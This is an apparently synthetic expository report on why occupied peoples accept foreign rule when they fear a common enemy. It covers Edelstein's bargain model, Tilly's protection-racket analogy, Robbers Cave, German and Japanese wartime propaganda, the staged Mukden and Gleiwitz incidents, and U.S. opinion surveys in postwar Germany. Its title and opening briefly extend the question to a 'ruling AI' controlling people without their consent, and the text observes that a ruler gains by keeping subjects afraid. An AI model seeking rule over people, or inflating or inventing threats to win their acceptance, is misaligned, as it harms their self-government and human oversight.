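# Common enemies and the acceptance of foreign rule, from military occupations to a ruling AI

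## Why a common enemy might make foreign rule acceptable

Occupied populations usually want the occupation to end, but some have wanted the foreigners to stay for a while. A common explanation is that ruler and ruled feared the same third power. The usual examples are the American-led occupations after 1945, when that power was the Soviet Union. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, later recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin but were often criticized in the American zone. The political scientist David Edelstein, who quotes the remark in *Occupational Hazards* (2004), attributes the difference to how near people were to the Soviet threat. Berlin lay inside the Soviet zone of Germany, so people there had the strongest reason to want American troops close by. However, a former governor's memory of his own popularity is weak evidence, and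 Germans elsewhere may have had other complaints.

If fear of a third power makes people tolerate a ruler, the ruler has a reason to keep them afraid. A common enemy might also lead people to accept a ruling AI, though this is more speculative. A ruling AI here means an AI system, or a group of them, in effective control of a human population that never consented to it.

### Occupation, acceptance and acquiescence

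Following Edelstein, this report uses "occupation" to mean control of a territory by an outside power that claims no permanent sovereignty over it and intends from the start to leave, even if it names no date. Edelstein therefore excludes colonies, annexations, and wartime regimes such as German rule in France, which Germany meant to keep under its control. Such regimes also appealed to common enemies, and they are called wartime or annexing regimes below.

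People accept an occupation if they would rather the occupier stayed for now. Surveys, votes and willing cooperation can show this. Acquiescence means only that people do not resist, which may be, for example, because they fear reprisal, are exhausted or lack weapons.

A lack of unrest is therefore weak evidence that people accept their ruler. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argues that a government which holds most of the means of violence is hard to resist, whatever its subjects think of it. He adopts Arthur Stinchcombe's view that an authority's standing depends mostly on whether other power-holders back its decisions, and rather little on whether its subjects assent. On that view, a ruler can be secure without being accepted by the people it rules.

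The occupation of the German Rhineland after the First World War shows how hard it is to tell welcome from exhaustion. American troops arrived expecting open hatred and found almost none. Edelstein reads this as a ruined population welcoming its occupiers, but people too tired to object would have looked much the same. The occupation also broke down before its planned fifteen years were up. Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's long-term interests and was worth what the occupier gave up. Acceptance may help an occupation succeed by this measure, but success doesn't prove that the population accepted foreign rule.

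### Edelstein's two-sided bargain

Edelstein argues that occupiers can rarely achieve their goals quickly. The occupation of Japan, for example, lasted almost seven years and began with 450,000 troops. But the longer foreign rule lasts, the more impatient the population is likely to become, and even a small nationalist minority can make the occupation harder to sustain than the occupier is willing to accept. The occupier's own public also grows impatient, so both sides tend to want the occupation to end before it has achieved anything lasting.

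A threat from a third power makes both the population and the occupier more willing to continue the occupation. The population fears the third power, so it holds back its nationalism and gives up self-rule for a time in return for protection. This gives the occupier the years it needs. The occupier is willing to stay and spend money because it too would lose something valuable if the third power took the territory.

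Edelstein argues that great powers occupy other countries far more for their own security than for ideals such as democracy, and that they lose interest in places that do not matter to them. An occupier that protects a country out of self-interest will stop when that interest ends. The United States, for example, occupied Haiti in 1915 partly out of concern about Germany. By 1934 no outside danger justified staying, conditions in Haiti seemed to be getting worse, and the Americans left.

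The population's acceptance and the occupier's commitment also reinforce each other. An occupation costs less when the population does not resist, so the occupier's public stays patient. An occupier that clearly intends to stay is a more valuable protector, which gives the population more reason to accept its rule.

Edelstein thinks a shared external threat is only one of the conditions that help an occupation succeed. He also looks for a population that needs help rebuilding after a destructive war, and a believable promise that the occupier will eventually leave. Germany and Japan lay in ruins when their occupations began, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm there came from fear of the Soviet Union and how much from hunger and destruction. Other occupations offer little help in separating these causes, because every case in which Edelstein finds a shared external threat dates from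 the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War.

The bargain works only if ruler and ruled agree on what the threat is. Britain occupied Egypt in the late nineteenth century partly because it feared French control of the Suez Canal. Egyptians wanted to be free of all European occupiers, and did not see Britain as a protector against France. The occupied population can also disagree among themselves. In southern Korea after 1945, the conservative leaders whom the United States supported shared Washington's fear of the Soviet Union, partly from conviction and partly to keep American backing. The wider public was more sceptical of both the Soviet threat and American backing. A shared external threat is therefore a danger that comes from outside the territory and frightens most of the occupied population, not only the occupier and its local allies.

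Threats from groups inside the territory tend to have the opposite effect. One group may value the occupier's protection from another, but the other group will see the occupier's soldiers as an obstacle to its own aims. Edelstein allows an exception only where the different groups all want the territory held together under the occupier's protection and the occupier believes that a break-up would endanger its own security. A neighbouring state's claim to part of the territory makes matters worse, because people with ties to that state may prefer annexation to the occupation. Edelstein sees Serbian and Croatian claims as a constant danger of this sort in Bosnia after the 1995 peace agreement.

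### A rule for one person's choice

A small formula can illustrate what the bargain Edelstein describes depends on. None of the works discussed here contains this formula.

Let h be the harm that a person expects from the occupation, and H the harm that the same person expects from conquest by the third power. Let q0 be the chance of conquest if the occupier leaves, as that person sees it, and q1 the chance if the occupier stays. If the occupier leaves, the expected harm is q0 × H. If it stays, the person bears h for certain and still runs some risk of conquest, so the expected harm is h + q1 × H. The person prefers the occupier to stay when h + q1 × H is smaller than q0 × H, or, rearranged:

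h < (q0 − q1) × H

The right-hand side is the value of the occupier's protection. Suppose that H is 100 and h is 10, and that the person puts the chance of conquest at 0.30 without the occupier (q0) and 0.05 with it. Protection is then worth 0.25 × 100, or 25, which is more than 10, so the person wants the occupier to stay. If q0 is 0.10 instead and nothing else changes, protection is worth only 5, and the same person wants the occupier gone. The preference changes when q0 crosses 0.15.

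| What the person believes | q0 | q1 | h | Value of protection | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest is fairly likely without the occupier | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 25 | Stay |
| Conquest is unlikely either way | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | Leave |
| Conquest is fairly likely, and the occupier could hardly stop it | 0.30 | 0.28 | 10 | 2 | Leave |
| Conquest is fairly likely, but the occupier is almost as bad | 0.30 | 0.05 | 90 | 25 | Leave |

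The rule depends on the chance of conquest that people believe in, not the true chance. A person who believes the chance is 0.30 will want the occupier to stay even if the third power has no plans to invade and the true chance is close to zero. If the true chance is 0.30 but people believe it is 0.10, they will want the occupier to leave, and they may regret it. Two neighbours who suffer equally under the occupation can disagree about whether it should continue because they read different newspapers and so judge the threat differently.

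The rule also helps explain why agreement on the threat matters so much. The last row of the table is roughly the Egyptian case, in which no plausible fear of one foreign power would make rule by another acceptable. Someone who would welcome the third power's arrival, such as a member of a minority that wants to join the state next door, has a negative H and sees the occupier's protection as another harm.

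People don't actually make this calculation, and h is not a fixed number. It is likely to rise as the occupation drags on, and faster if people suspect that the occupier will never leave, which may explain why Edelstein wants a believable promise of withdrawal. The rule also covers only acceptance, meaning what people prefer. Someone who wants the occupier gone may still keep quiet because resistance is dangerous.

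### Simmel, Coser and the boys at Robbers Cave

The idea that a common enemy unites people long predates the study of occupations. In his essay *The Sociology of Conflict*, published in English in 1904, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a group at war has to concentrate its energies as a single fighter does. War requires central command, he wrote, and despotism provides it most easily. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, he repeats reports that the Inuit of Greenland, who had no chiefs, also had no inclination for war and settled their quarrels by singing satirical verses at each other in front of a crowd.

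Simmel thought that conflict could either unite a group or divide it. In peacetime, people who dislike each other can belong to the same group by keeping out of each other's way. Danger forces them together, and then they must either put up with each other or part. A family with deep but hidden differences may come out of a crisis united for years or broken for good. A foreign war may be a divided state's last chance to heal its divisions, or it may break the state apart.

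He also expected unity to fade once the enemy was gone. He thought Protestantism split into liberal and orthodox camps when the opponent it had protested against stopped fighting. His example closest to foreign rule is the late Roman Empire, which he said rested on protection from one side and devotion from the other. He suggested that this bond had perhaps already weakened, but that nobody noticed until there was no common enemy left to hide it. This account is historically doubtful, because the western empire had many enemies in the fifth century. Still, his reasoning leads him to a point that matters a good deal for rulers, that it may be "political sagacity" for a group to make sure it has enemies.

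Half a century later, the American sociologist Lewis Coser (1956) argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* that the effect depends on the kind of group. Groups in constant struggle with outsiders demand complete loyalty from their members and suppress disagreement. When disagreement does break out, the group splits or drives the dissenters away. Looser groups can tolerate many small quarrels, and because people who are opponents in one quarrel may be allies in another, no single quarrel splits the group. Coser's argument gives another reason to be wary of treating an absence of protest as a sign of unity, because members of a threatened society may be hiding grievances that build up over time.

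The best-known experiment in this tradition is often remembered as a study of common enemies, though it did not quite test their effect. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for boys of about eleven who had never met. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team let two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, form separately, then had them compete in a tournament. The boys were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins. In the last stage, the team tried to make peace. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, and one lunch ended in a food fight.

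The staff eased the hostility with a series of problems that neither group could solve alone. In one, they secretly shut off the camp's drinking water, piled boulders over the valve and stuffed a tap with sacking. The boys searched the pipeline, found the tank, and took turns trying to clear the tap. The goodwill was gone by that evening, when they were throwing food at each other again. The hostility faded only after further shared tasks, such as paying jointly for a film.

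Sherif had used a common enemy as an expedient at an earlier, less well-known camp in 1949. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that it was effective in bringing the groups together, but that he left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts later. The famous 1954 result is therefore about a common task, and the evidence for a common enemy comes from the 1949 camp.

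Later criticism weakens both results. For *The view from the boys* (2014), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry traced some of the former campers and interviewed staff, and found that the adults had intervened heavily. At a camp in 1953, staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. The boys complained of bias, and one found a notebook of observations that confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment in which they were supposed to fight. Sherif later dismissed that camp as a failure. At Robbers Cave, staff let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the team would go home if it lost. Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point, made in 1976, that the experimenters were a third group in the experiments.

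Billig's point raises the main difficulty in applying this research to foreign rule, which is that the Eagles and the Rattlers were equals and neither had to obey the other. Simmel and Coser likewise wrote mainly about what holds a group's members together. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of later research, lists similar effects, such as emotional bonds between members and a readiness to make sacrifices for the group. An occupier, however, is an outsider that gives orders and that the population did not choose. Cohesion among the occupied could even work against the occupier, because people who unite against an enemy may decide that the occupier is the enemy. Simmel's link between war and despotism is more relevant to obedience, but it explains why a group might submit to a strong leader of its own, not to a foreigner. Edelstein's exchange of self-rule for protection provides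 one reason a group might submit to a foreigner.

### Real, exaggerated, invented and provoked threats

Whether protection justifies what a ruler takes in return depends partly on where the danger comes from. Tilly compares governments with protection rackets. A racketeer produces a danger and then charges people for protection against it. A legitimate protector provides protection that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears, and its claim to legitimacy is stronger if it charges no more than its competitors would. Tilly thinks that many governments act like racketeers, because they commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war. He drew the argument from several centuries of European state-building, but admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". His comparison is better read as a way of sorting cases than as a finding about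 how many governments behave like this.

Four kinds of threat need separate names. A presented threat is a real danger that a ruler points to to justify its rule. An exaggerated threat is a real danger that the ruler describes as larger or nearer than it is. A fabricated threat does not exist, but false reports or staged events make people believe in it. A provoked threat is a real danger caused by the ruler's own actions. Fabricated and provoked threats correspond to the dangers that Tilly calls "imaginary" or consequences of a government's "own activities", and these are the ones that turn protection into a racket.

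A single episode can combine a provoked threat with a convenient fiction. At Robbers Cave, the staff caused a real water shortage. They also told the boys, falsely, that vandals had tampered with the water system in the past, so that nobody would blame the camp.

The decision rule shows what a ruler can gain by persuading people that q0 is higher. With q0 at 0.30, protection is worth 25 to the person in the example, who would accept any occupation whose burden is less than that. If the ruler persuades the same person that q0 is 0.60, protection is worth 55, and the ruler can impose more than twice the burden before the person wants the occupation to end. Tilly makes a similar point with a model from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who can defend his subjects and keep them in line for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes, keeps 25 million as tribute. Lane expected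 a government that truly belonged to its citizens to hold that tribute down, and a self-interested monarch to push it as high as possible. An occupier does not answer to the people it governs, so in this respect it is closer to the monarch.

Exaggerating or fabricating a threat raises people's estimate of q0, the chance of conquest after the occupier has left, without changing q0 itself, and better information can correct the estimate. Provoked threats are harder to expose, because people who look for the danger will find it. If a third power masses troops on the border only because the occupier has built bases there, the troops are real and the fear is reasonable. But the occupier's departure might remove the third power's reason to attack, so the troops are much weaker evidence of q0 than of the current danger.

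## Occupiers who announced or staged a common enemy, 1931–1945

During the Second World War, Germany and Japan both told the peoples they conquered that they faced a common enemy. Germany called its war after June 1941 a European crusade against Bolshevism, and Japan said it was freeing Asia from Western colonial rule. Both meant to stay, so neither regime counts as an occupation in Edelstein's sense. Roshwald's *Occupied* describes German plans to settle colonists on plantations in Soviet territory, and a Japanese design for a regional order in which each nation would have "its proper place" and Japan would stand at the top. The two cases are still a useful test because the enemies they named were real, and many of the people they addressed had recently lived under those enemies' rule.

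Germany's leaders did not take their own slogan seriously. Two days before the invasion of the Soviet Union, Alfred Rosenberg, who soon became minister for the occupied East, told colleagues that Germany was going to war to pursue German world policy and make the Reich safe, not to save "the poor Russian" (Stahel, *Joining Hitler's Crusade*). The invasion excited anti-communists across the continent, and within days the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, saw how useful the crusade could be. Núñez Seixas (2012), in *La “Cruzada europea contra el bolchevismo”*, adds that German propaganda combined this appeal with a claim that the invasion had forestalled a Soviet plan to conquer Europe. That claim was a pretext, although Soviet rule was a real danger to the countries on its border.

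### Who welcomed the Germans in 1941

The German appeal worked best where Soviet rule was recent. The Soviet Union had taken western Ukraine from Poland in 1939 and annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 1940. In an interview with Reis in *Between myth and reality*, the historian Arūnas Bubnys says that the Soviets deported about 17,000 people from Lithuania to Siberia in two days in June 1941, a week before the German attack. He thinks that most ethnic Lithuanians were by then waiting for a German-Soviet war and expected it to restore their independence. When the war came, Lithuanians rose against the Soviets and formed a provisional government. Alenius (2019) recounts in *Balancing between dissent and conformity* that in Estonia, men who had hidden in the forests to avoid Soviet conscription drove Soviet troops out of some places before the Germans arrived.

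The historian John-Paul Himka, interviewed by Ford (2021) in *Occupation, Collaboration, Resistance?*, says that the Soviet authorities arrested and deported hundreds of thousands of people from western Ukraine, including Poles and Jews as well as Ukrainians. Before retreating, the Soviet secret police murdered about 15,000 political prisoners in Galicia and Volhynia. When the Germans arrived, the prisons were open and the townspeople could smell the bodies. They did not need propaganda to believe that the Soviet Union was dangerous.

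The number of people who welcomed the Germans is harder to establish. Stahel cites German army reports that around 90 per cent of Ukrainians were friendly, but an invading army is a poor judge of its own popularity, and civilians had good reason to appear friendly to armed soldiers. Germany also filmed the friendliest scenes. A newsreel catalogued by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum shows a woman handing a German soldier bread and salt, the traditional gift of hospitality, and volunteers marching off to fight Bolshevism. Ukraine Solidarity Campaign's *Ukraine in the Second World War* (2019) describes this image of Ukraine as "grossly overwrought". The image came from a measured welcome in the newly annexed west, and later suited Americans who hoped to turn Soviet citizens against Moscow during the Cold War.

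People in the older Soviet parts of Ukraine mostly waited to see what the Germans would do. They had lived through the famine of 1932–33 and years of political terror, so suffering alone does not seem to explain where the Germans were welcomed. Himka, drawing on other scholars' research, suggests that people had grown used to Soviet rule after twenty years and remembered the German occupation of 1918 as a time of peasant revolts. Stahel, however, reports that some older people remembered that occupation fondly. Western Ukraine also had a nationalist underground that had survived two years of Soviet rule and was already allied with Germany, so it could turn relief at the Soviet retreat into a political welcome.

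For Jews, the Germans were the greater danger from the start. German propaganda treated Jews and Bolsheviks as a single enemy, so the supposed common enemy included a large part of the occupied population. Naming a common enemy won Germany some willing helpers, and their help included murdering their Jewish neighbours. Bubnys says the portrayal of Jews as servants of the Soviet regime was very influential in Lithuania. About 208,000 Jews lived there before the invasion, and the Germans and their local helpers murdered about 150,000 of them in 1941 alone. Ten of the 28 Lithuanian police battalions took part in the Holocaust. Ukrainian militiamen joined pogroms in Galicia and Volhynia in the summer of 1941.

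### How the welcome ended

Political leaders were disillusioned first, because Germany refused them independence almost at once. On 30 June 1941 Ukrainian nationalists set up a government in Lviv, and the Germans sent its leaders to concentration camps, according to Volhynia Massacre's *The German Occupation, and the Holocaust*. Germany dissolved the Lithuanian provisional government in August. In Estonia, Jüri Uluots, the last prime minister before the Soviet annexation, proposed a domestic administration alongside the German one. Germany turned him down and installed Hjalmar Mäe, who was content for Estonia to become part of a greater Germany. Bubnys thinks that most politically aware Lithuanians had stopped seeing the Germans as liberators by late summer or autumn, which would mean the belief lasted two to five months.

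Bubnys says that the German and Lithuanian administrations cooperated without serious trouble until the spring of 1943, when Lithuanians boycotted a call to form an SS legion. The national resistance stayed peaceful and relied on an illegal press, boycotts and some sabotage. Germany still took some 60,000 Lithuanians for forced labour and conscripted about 15,000 into military units, though Bubnys considers these numbers low compared with those in Latvia and Estonia.

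By then Germany was losing the war, so people may have turned away because it could no longer protect them rather than because of how it had treated them. Western Ukraine helps separate the two explanations. Galicia and Volhynia had both been under Soviet rule since 1939, and many Ukrainians in both had greeted the Germans. Germany then governed them differently. Volhynia became part of the Reichskommissariat Ukraine, whose governor, Erich Koch, despised the population. His administration starved the cities, razed villages, and seized young people leaving church or dances and sent them to work in Germany. In Galicia, German officials favoured Ukrainians over Poles, and a Ukrainian police force sometimes warned young people before a round-up.

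By the summer of 1943, opinion in the two regions had diverged. In Volhynia, nationalists had to start fighting the Germans to keep the population's trust. In Galicia, tens of thousands of Ukrainians volunteered for a new division of the Waffen-SS, the SS's military branch. People in both regions could see that the war was going badly for Germany, so the difference in how the Germans treated them probably mattered a good deal. The comparison is imperfect because Galicia had once belonged to Austria, and Himka notes that many senior German officials there were Austrians who shared its culture. He also bases part of his account on conversations with elderly members of Lviv's intelligentsia, who may have had an easier war than most.

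### Volunteers and collaborators in western Europe

Few Europeans enlisted to fight in the crusade, which suggests that it did not persuade many. Stahel counts some 47,000 foreign volunteers in German service by the beginning of 1942, including about 6,200 ethnic Germans from other countries. Núñez Seixas estimates that about 115,000 men from western and northern Europe volunteered for the eastern front over the whole war. More than 40 per cent came from Spain, which Germany never occupied. The total was a little over 1 per cent of the invading forces.

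Even those who enlisted often had other reasons. Núñez Seixas cites a survey, taken soon after the war, of 5,107 Danes who had served in the Waffen-SS. Of these, 39.9 per cent gave Nazi sympathies and anti-communism as their reason, 36.9 per cent said they had joined out of need or to escape difficulties in their lives, and 6.4 per cent wanted to escape unemployment. The first figure may be too low, because men facing punishment for collaboration had a motive to play down their politics.

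Enlistment is an even worse guide to opinion in the east. Hitler had insisted that only Germans should carry arms, but local commanders short of men ignored the rule. Many of their recruits were Soviet prisoners of war, for whom enlisting was often the only way to stay alive, as more than 60 per cent of those in the camps died in the first year of the war.

In France, which had never experienced Soviet rule, the anti-Bolshevik appeal drew relatively few volunteers. About 6,000 Frenchmen enlisted in the Legion of French Volunteers against Bolshevism and fought in German uniform, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The files of the LVF and the Légion tricolore*. The country had about 40 million people. But Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy had collaborated with Germany since 1940, before the crusade against Bolshevism began.

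Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, trace French collaboration to domestic politics. Right-wing nationalists, who had wide support among French elites, expected Germany to win and saw collaboration as a chance to suppress the left. Most ordinary people went along passively, which is closer to acquiescence than to acceptance. Resisters were nationalists too, so nationalism cannot explain who took which side. On this account, the collaborators' main enemy was the French left. Persecution then drove some on the left into armed resistance.

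Local evidence partly supports this argument. For *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher built a database of violent events from about 160,000 file cards that French historians compiled after the war. Their preliminary finding is that the number of political extremists in an area, left and right, shaped both German repression and French resistance. They also found a reason not to treat resistance as a measure of opinion. Near the line between the German-run zone and Vichy territory, violent resistance was more common on the German side because the railways worth attacking were there, not because people resented direct rule more.

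Trust in a national hero also encouraged collaboration, whatever people thought of communism. Chance determined which French regiments served under Pétain at the battle of Verdun in 1916. *Heroes and Villains*, which uses intelligence files on 95,314 people, finds that the home towns of those regiments later produced 7 per cent more collaborators than other towns.

Anti-communism was least persuasive when Germany wanted something in return. In June 1942 the French premier, Pierre Laval, said on the radio that he hoped for a German victory because communism would otherwise remain a danger in Europe. The Pittsburgh Press (1942), in *Laval*, reported that he then asked workers to go to Germany, saying that Hitler would not otherwise release French prisoners of war. Germany would release one prisoner for every three skilled workers, according to the French Labour Ministry. Too few volunteered,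 and in February 1943 Vichy made labour service compulsory for entire age groups. About 600,000 French workers went to Germany between 1942 and 1944, most of them under compulsion. Many young men went into hiding instead, and some joined the armed resistance.

### Japan's war against the colonial powers

Japan could more plausibly claim to be a liberator. Britain, the Netherlands and the United States ruled the countries Japan invaded in 1941 and 1942, and many people there wanted them to leave. But Roshwald points out that the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, Japan's name for its regional order, also served to keep other powers out. Japan announced it in July 1940 partly because it feared that Germany, having defeated the Netherlands and France, would move into their Asian colonies.

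Japan raised an army in Burma by appealing to a common enemy. Japanese officers secretly trained about thirty young nationalists, including Aung San. The group helped form the Burma Independence Army and marched in with the invaders. The army attracted more than ten thousand recruits within months. Japan declared Burma independent in August 1943, but its troops remained and its officers kept the real power. Japan also conscripted Burmese labourers to build a railway between Burma and Thailand, where tens of thousands of Asian workers died. In March 1945 Aung San turned the army, by then roughly ten thousand strong, against the Japanese. British forces were already retaking the country, which suggests he acted out of calculation as well as disillusion. Many Karen, a minority with close ties to the British, had never shared the enthusiasm for Japan. In 1942 soldiers of the new army had massacred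 Karen villagers in the Irrawaddy delta.

Crowds in Indonesia also greeted the Japanese in March 1942, some waving the red and white nationalist flag. Japan banned the flag within weeks. A propaganda campaign that presented Japan as Asia's leader and protector had faded by the end of the year. In May 1943 the Japanese leadership secretly decided to keep Java, Sumatra and most of the other islands as imperial territory, and it promised them independence only in September 1944, when Japan was losing the war. Estimates of how many Javanese worked as *rōmusha*, or conscripted labourers, range from four to ten million, and the higher figures include people who served briefly near home. Japan shipped perhaps 300,000 of them overseas, and many never returned. Nationalist leaders such as Sukarno still cooperated, because Japan let them address mass audiences and trained tens of thousands of Indonesian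 soldiers.

The anti-colonial appeal was weakest in the Philippines, where the United States had already promised independence for 1946. Japan was offering to free Filipinos from a ruler that was about to leave, and its soldiers were far more brutal than the Americans. After the war, the American army recognized about 260,000 Filipinos as guerrillas. Recognition came with back pay, so some of the claims were doubtful, but the army also rejected a large majority of applicants.

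Roshwald argues that the war made Japanese and German rule more alike. Both governments had expected conquest to pay for itself, and they exploited the conquered countries more heavily as their enemies grew stronger. In Southeast Asia, Japan cut farmers off from their Western export markets and imposed a command economy that gave them little reason to produce. As the war went on, the promise of liberation appealed less to people who were short of food.

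### Mukden and Gleiwitz

Both powers also faked attacks on themselves. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force guarding the South Manchuria Railway, set off a small explosion beside the track near Mukden (now Shenyang) and blamed Chinese soldiers. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army attacked the nearby Chinese garrison that night and overran most of Manchuria within five months. The officers had acted without their government's approval, so they needed Tokyo and the Japanese public, as well as foreign powers, to believe this account.

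China disputed the story immediately. A League of Nations commission led by Britain's Lord Lytton reported in October 1932 that the Japanese operations were not legitimate self-defence, though it allowed that officers on the spot might have thought they were. Fuller proof of the plot emerged only after 1945, and one of the plotters, Hanaya Tadashi, published an account of it in 1956.

On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man known for his Polish sympathies, whom the police had arrested the day before. The SS staged other border incidents that night, passing off murdered concentration camp prisoners as Polish casualties. Germany invaded Poland the next morning, and Hitler cited border incidents in his speech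 to parliament. On 22 August he had told his generals that he would supply a reason for the war, and that it did not matter whether anyone believed it. Britain and France did not believe it and declared war on 3 September. Alfred Naujocks, who had led the Gleiwitz raid, revealed the details in a November 1945 affidavit for the Nuremberg trials.

Neither incident was meant to win over the people the attackers were about to rule. Both stories cast those people's own side as the aggressor, and the people nearest the scene were the hardest to fool. Japan instead told the people of Manchuria that it was rescuing them from the misrule of the local warlord, Zhang Xueliang. The Lytton commission received about 1,550 letters from residents, and all but two were hostile to the new Japanese-backed state. People with a grievance are more likely to write, but writing was also risky, because the Japanese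 police tried to keep residents away from the commission.

In April 1943 Germany tried to make occupied Poles fear the Soviet Union. It announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers at Katyn and accused the Soviet secret police of killing them. The accusation was true, although Moscow denied it until 1990. Many Poles believed it, but it did little to reconcile them to a regime that was murdering Poles and Jews by the million.

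### Fearing one power and hating the other

People who had faced a real and recent enemy were at first willing to listen to Germany and Japan, but the occupiers' conduct then made their rule seem as bad as what people feared, or worse. Under the decision rule, the harm of occupation came to exceed the value of protection. In the Baltic states and western Ukraine, this happened while people still feared the Soviet Union.

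German police believed that most middle- and lower-ranking Estonian officials were only pretending to be pro-German, according to a July 1942 report that Alenius found in the archives. In their view, the officials wanted independence, sympathized with Finland and Britain, and were tied to Germany only by the common Soviet enemy. The officials hoped that Germany would first defeat the Soviet Union and then lose to the Western powers. The police were guessing at what people thought in private, but their conclusion was unwelcome to the Germans, which makes it more credible than German reports of friendly crowds.

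Resisters made similar calculations. According to Himka, Ukrainian nationalist partisans attacked German patrols and disrupted round-ups for forced labour, but they did not derail the supply trains that kept the German army fighting the Soviets. Lithuanians who had boycotted the SS legion prepared to fight the returning Soviets, and their guerrilla war lasted until 1953. Bubnys thinks a German victory would have been worse for Lithuania than Soviet rule was, because Germany planned to Germanize about a third of the population and remove the rest. Few Lithuanians could have known this at the time, so they may have misjudged the two dangers even when their fears were reasonable.

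The enemy's approach could also revive cooperation that the occupier had lost. When the Red Army reached the Estonian border in early 1944, Uluots, whose offer Germany had rejected in 1941, went on the radio to support a German call-up. About 38,000 men reported for service. Uluots still wanted Estonian independence, and that September, as the Germans withdrew, he helped form a government that tried to restore it before the Red Army took Tallinn.

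## West Germany and West Berlin, 1945–1955

By the summer of 1945 the Soviet Union, which German propaganda had presented as Europe's common enemy, occupied Germany together with the United States, Britain and France. Each power ran one zone of the country and one sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. American rule counts as an occupation in Edelstein's sense because the Americans meant to leave eventually. They surveyed the population regularly while their rule lasted. If fear of the Soviet Union led Germans to accept American rule, acceptance should have been highest where Soviet troops were closest, and it should have grown as relations with Moscow worsened. The surveys support the first prediction better than the second.

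### How the Americans measured opinion

In October 1945 the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS), set up a unit to survey opinion in the American Zone. It ran 72 major surveys in four years. The punch cards recording individual answers have disappeared, so nobody can reanalyse the answers, but 194 reports survive. *Public opinion in occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) summarizes all of them.

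The first surveys reached fewer than 500 people each. By April 1947 the unit was interviewing about 3,000 people in 241 communities. It had also surveyed West Berlin since March 1946, usually a few hundred people at a time. Interviewers picked every nth name from the list of ration-card holders, which covered nearly the whole population because almost everyone needed a card. A visiting American expert called it a "samplers' paradise". In January 1946, the unit's forecast of turnout in local elections was more accurate than any other estimate the military governor received.

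Frederick Williams, who first ran the unit, recalled that hardly anyone refused an interview, which he attributed to the authority of the occupying force. The low refusal rate made the samples more complete, but people who do not feel free to refuse an interview may not feel free to answer candidly either.

In November 1948 the unit tested how much people's answers depended on who they thought was asking. Two teams of interviewers put the same political questions to separate samples of West Berliners. One team said it worked for the military government and the other for a German opinion institute. The answers differed significantly, at the 95 per cent level, on a third of the questions, whereas chance alone would produce such differences on about one in twenty. The largest gap was 17.1 percentage points. Leo Crespi, then head of the unit, concluded that the surveys were still usable, but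 advised a safety margin of 10 points on sensitive questions, especially those about American prestige. Merritt and Merritt add that the answers given to the German institute were not necessarily truer.

The experiment took place during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when people had good reason to praise the Americans no matter who was asking. The bias may have been larger in the American Zone in 1946, when the occupation was newer and many people were waiting for the Americans to rule on their Nazi past.

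### Opinion in 1946

In April 1946, when the wartime allies were quarrelling but still governed Germany together, OMGUS asked people in the American Zone and the American sector of Berlin whether occupation by foreign powers was a national humiliation. On average, 62 per cent said no and 30 per cent said yes. Merritt and Merritt call this remarkable, and it is more favourable than one might expect less than a year after Germany's surrender.

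The result is uncertain. A strict reading of Crespi's advice would suggest moving 10 points from the favourable answer to the unfavourable one, which leaves 52 per cent favourable and 40 per cent unfavourable. A later OMGUS summary, covering surveys up to April 1947, gives figures of about 55 and 35 per cent, which the same correction would make about equal. The question also does not measure acceptance as defined here, because someone can want an occupation to end without thinking it a humiliation.

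A survey that November came closer to measuring acceptance. Of 188 community leaders in the American Zone and West Berlin, three-quarters expected the Americans to stay for at least ten years, and a quarter expected 20 years or more. Asked about their own estimate, 76 per cent thought the Americans should stay that long. This is strong support for a long occupation, but the respondents were unusual. All but three were men, more than half were employers, and over a quarter worked for German authorities that the Americans supervised. They had more to gain from the occupation than most Germans, and more reason to speak well of it.

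The wider public was becoming less satisfied with the Americans' work. In November 1945, 70 per cent of people in the American zone said that the Americans had furthered Germany's reconstruction. By September 1946, only 44 per cent did. Over the same ten months, relations between Washington and Moscow worsened, and the danger from the Soviet Union was, if anything, growing.

### Signs of fear before the Cold War

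Fear of the Soviet Union could have affected German attitudes as early as 1946, because many Germans had already encountered the Red Army. Soviet troops held all of Berlin for about two months before American and British forces arrived in July 1945. They raped women there on an enormous scale, and some estimates for the city reach 100,000 or more. The Soviet authorities also stripped factories and shipped the machinery east. In October 1946, when all four sectors voted for a city assembly, the communist-led Socialist Unity Party won less than 20 per cent.

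In the April 1946 survey, Berliners were warier of the Soviet Union than people in the zone were. In Berlin, 44 per cent singled it out as the power failing to cooperate, compared with 24 per cent in the zone. Berliners were also less likely to find the occupation humiliating. Seventy per cent said it was not a humiliation, compared with 59 per cent in the zone. Only 199 Berliners took part, but an 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Two years before the blockade, then, the people living closer to the Soviets also viewed the occupation more favourably.

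However, the same survey suggests another reason for the gap. Asked how the Americans had helped recovery, 63 per cent of Berliners mentioned food. Only 11 per cent did in the zone, where people spoke more vaguely of American interest and aid. Berlin was in ruins and could not feed itself, and the Americans were bringing in supplies. Gratitude for food, rather than hostility to the Red Army, could account for much of the city's goodwill.

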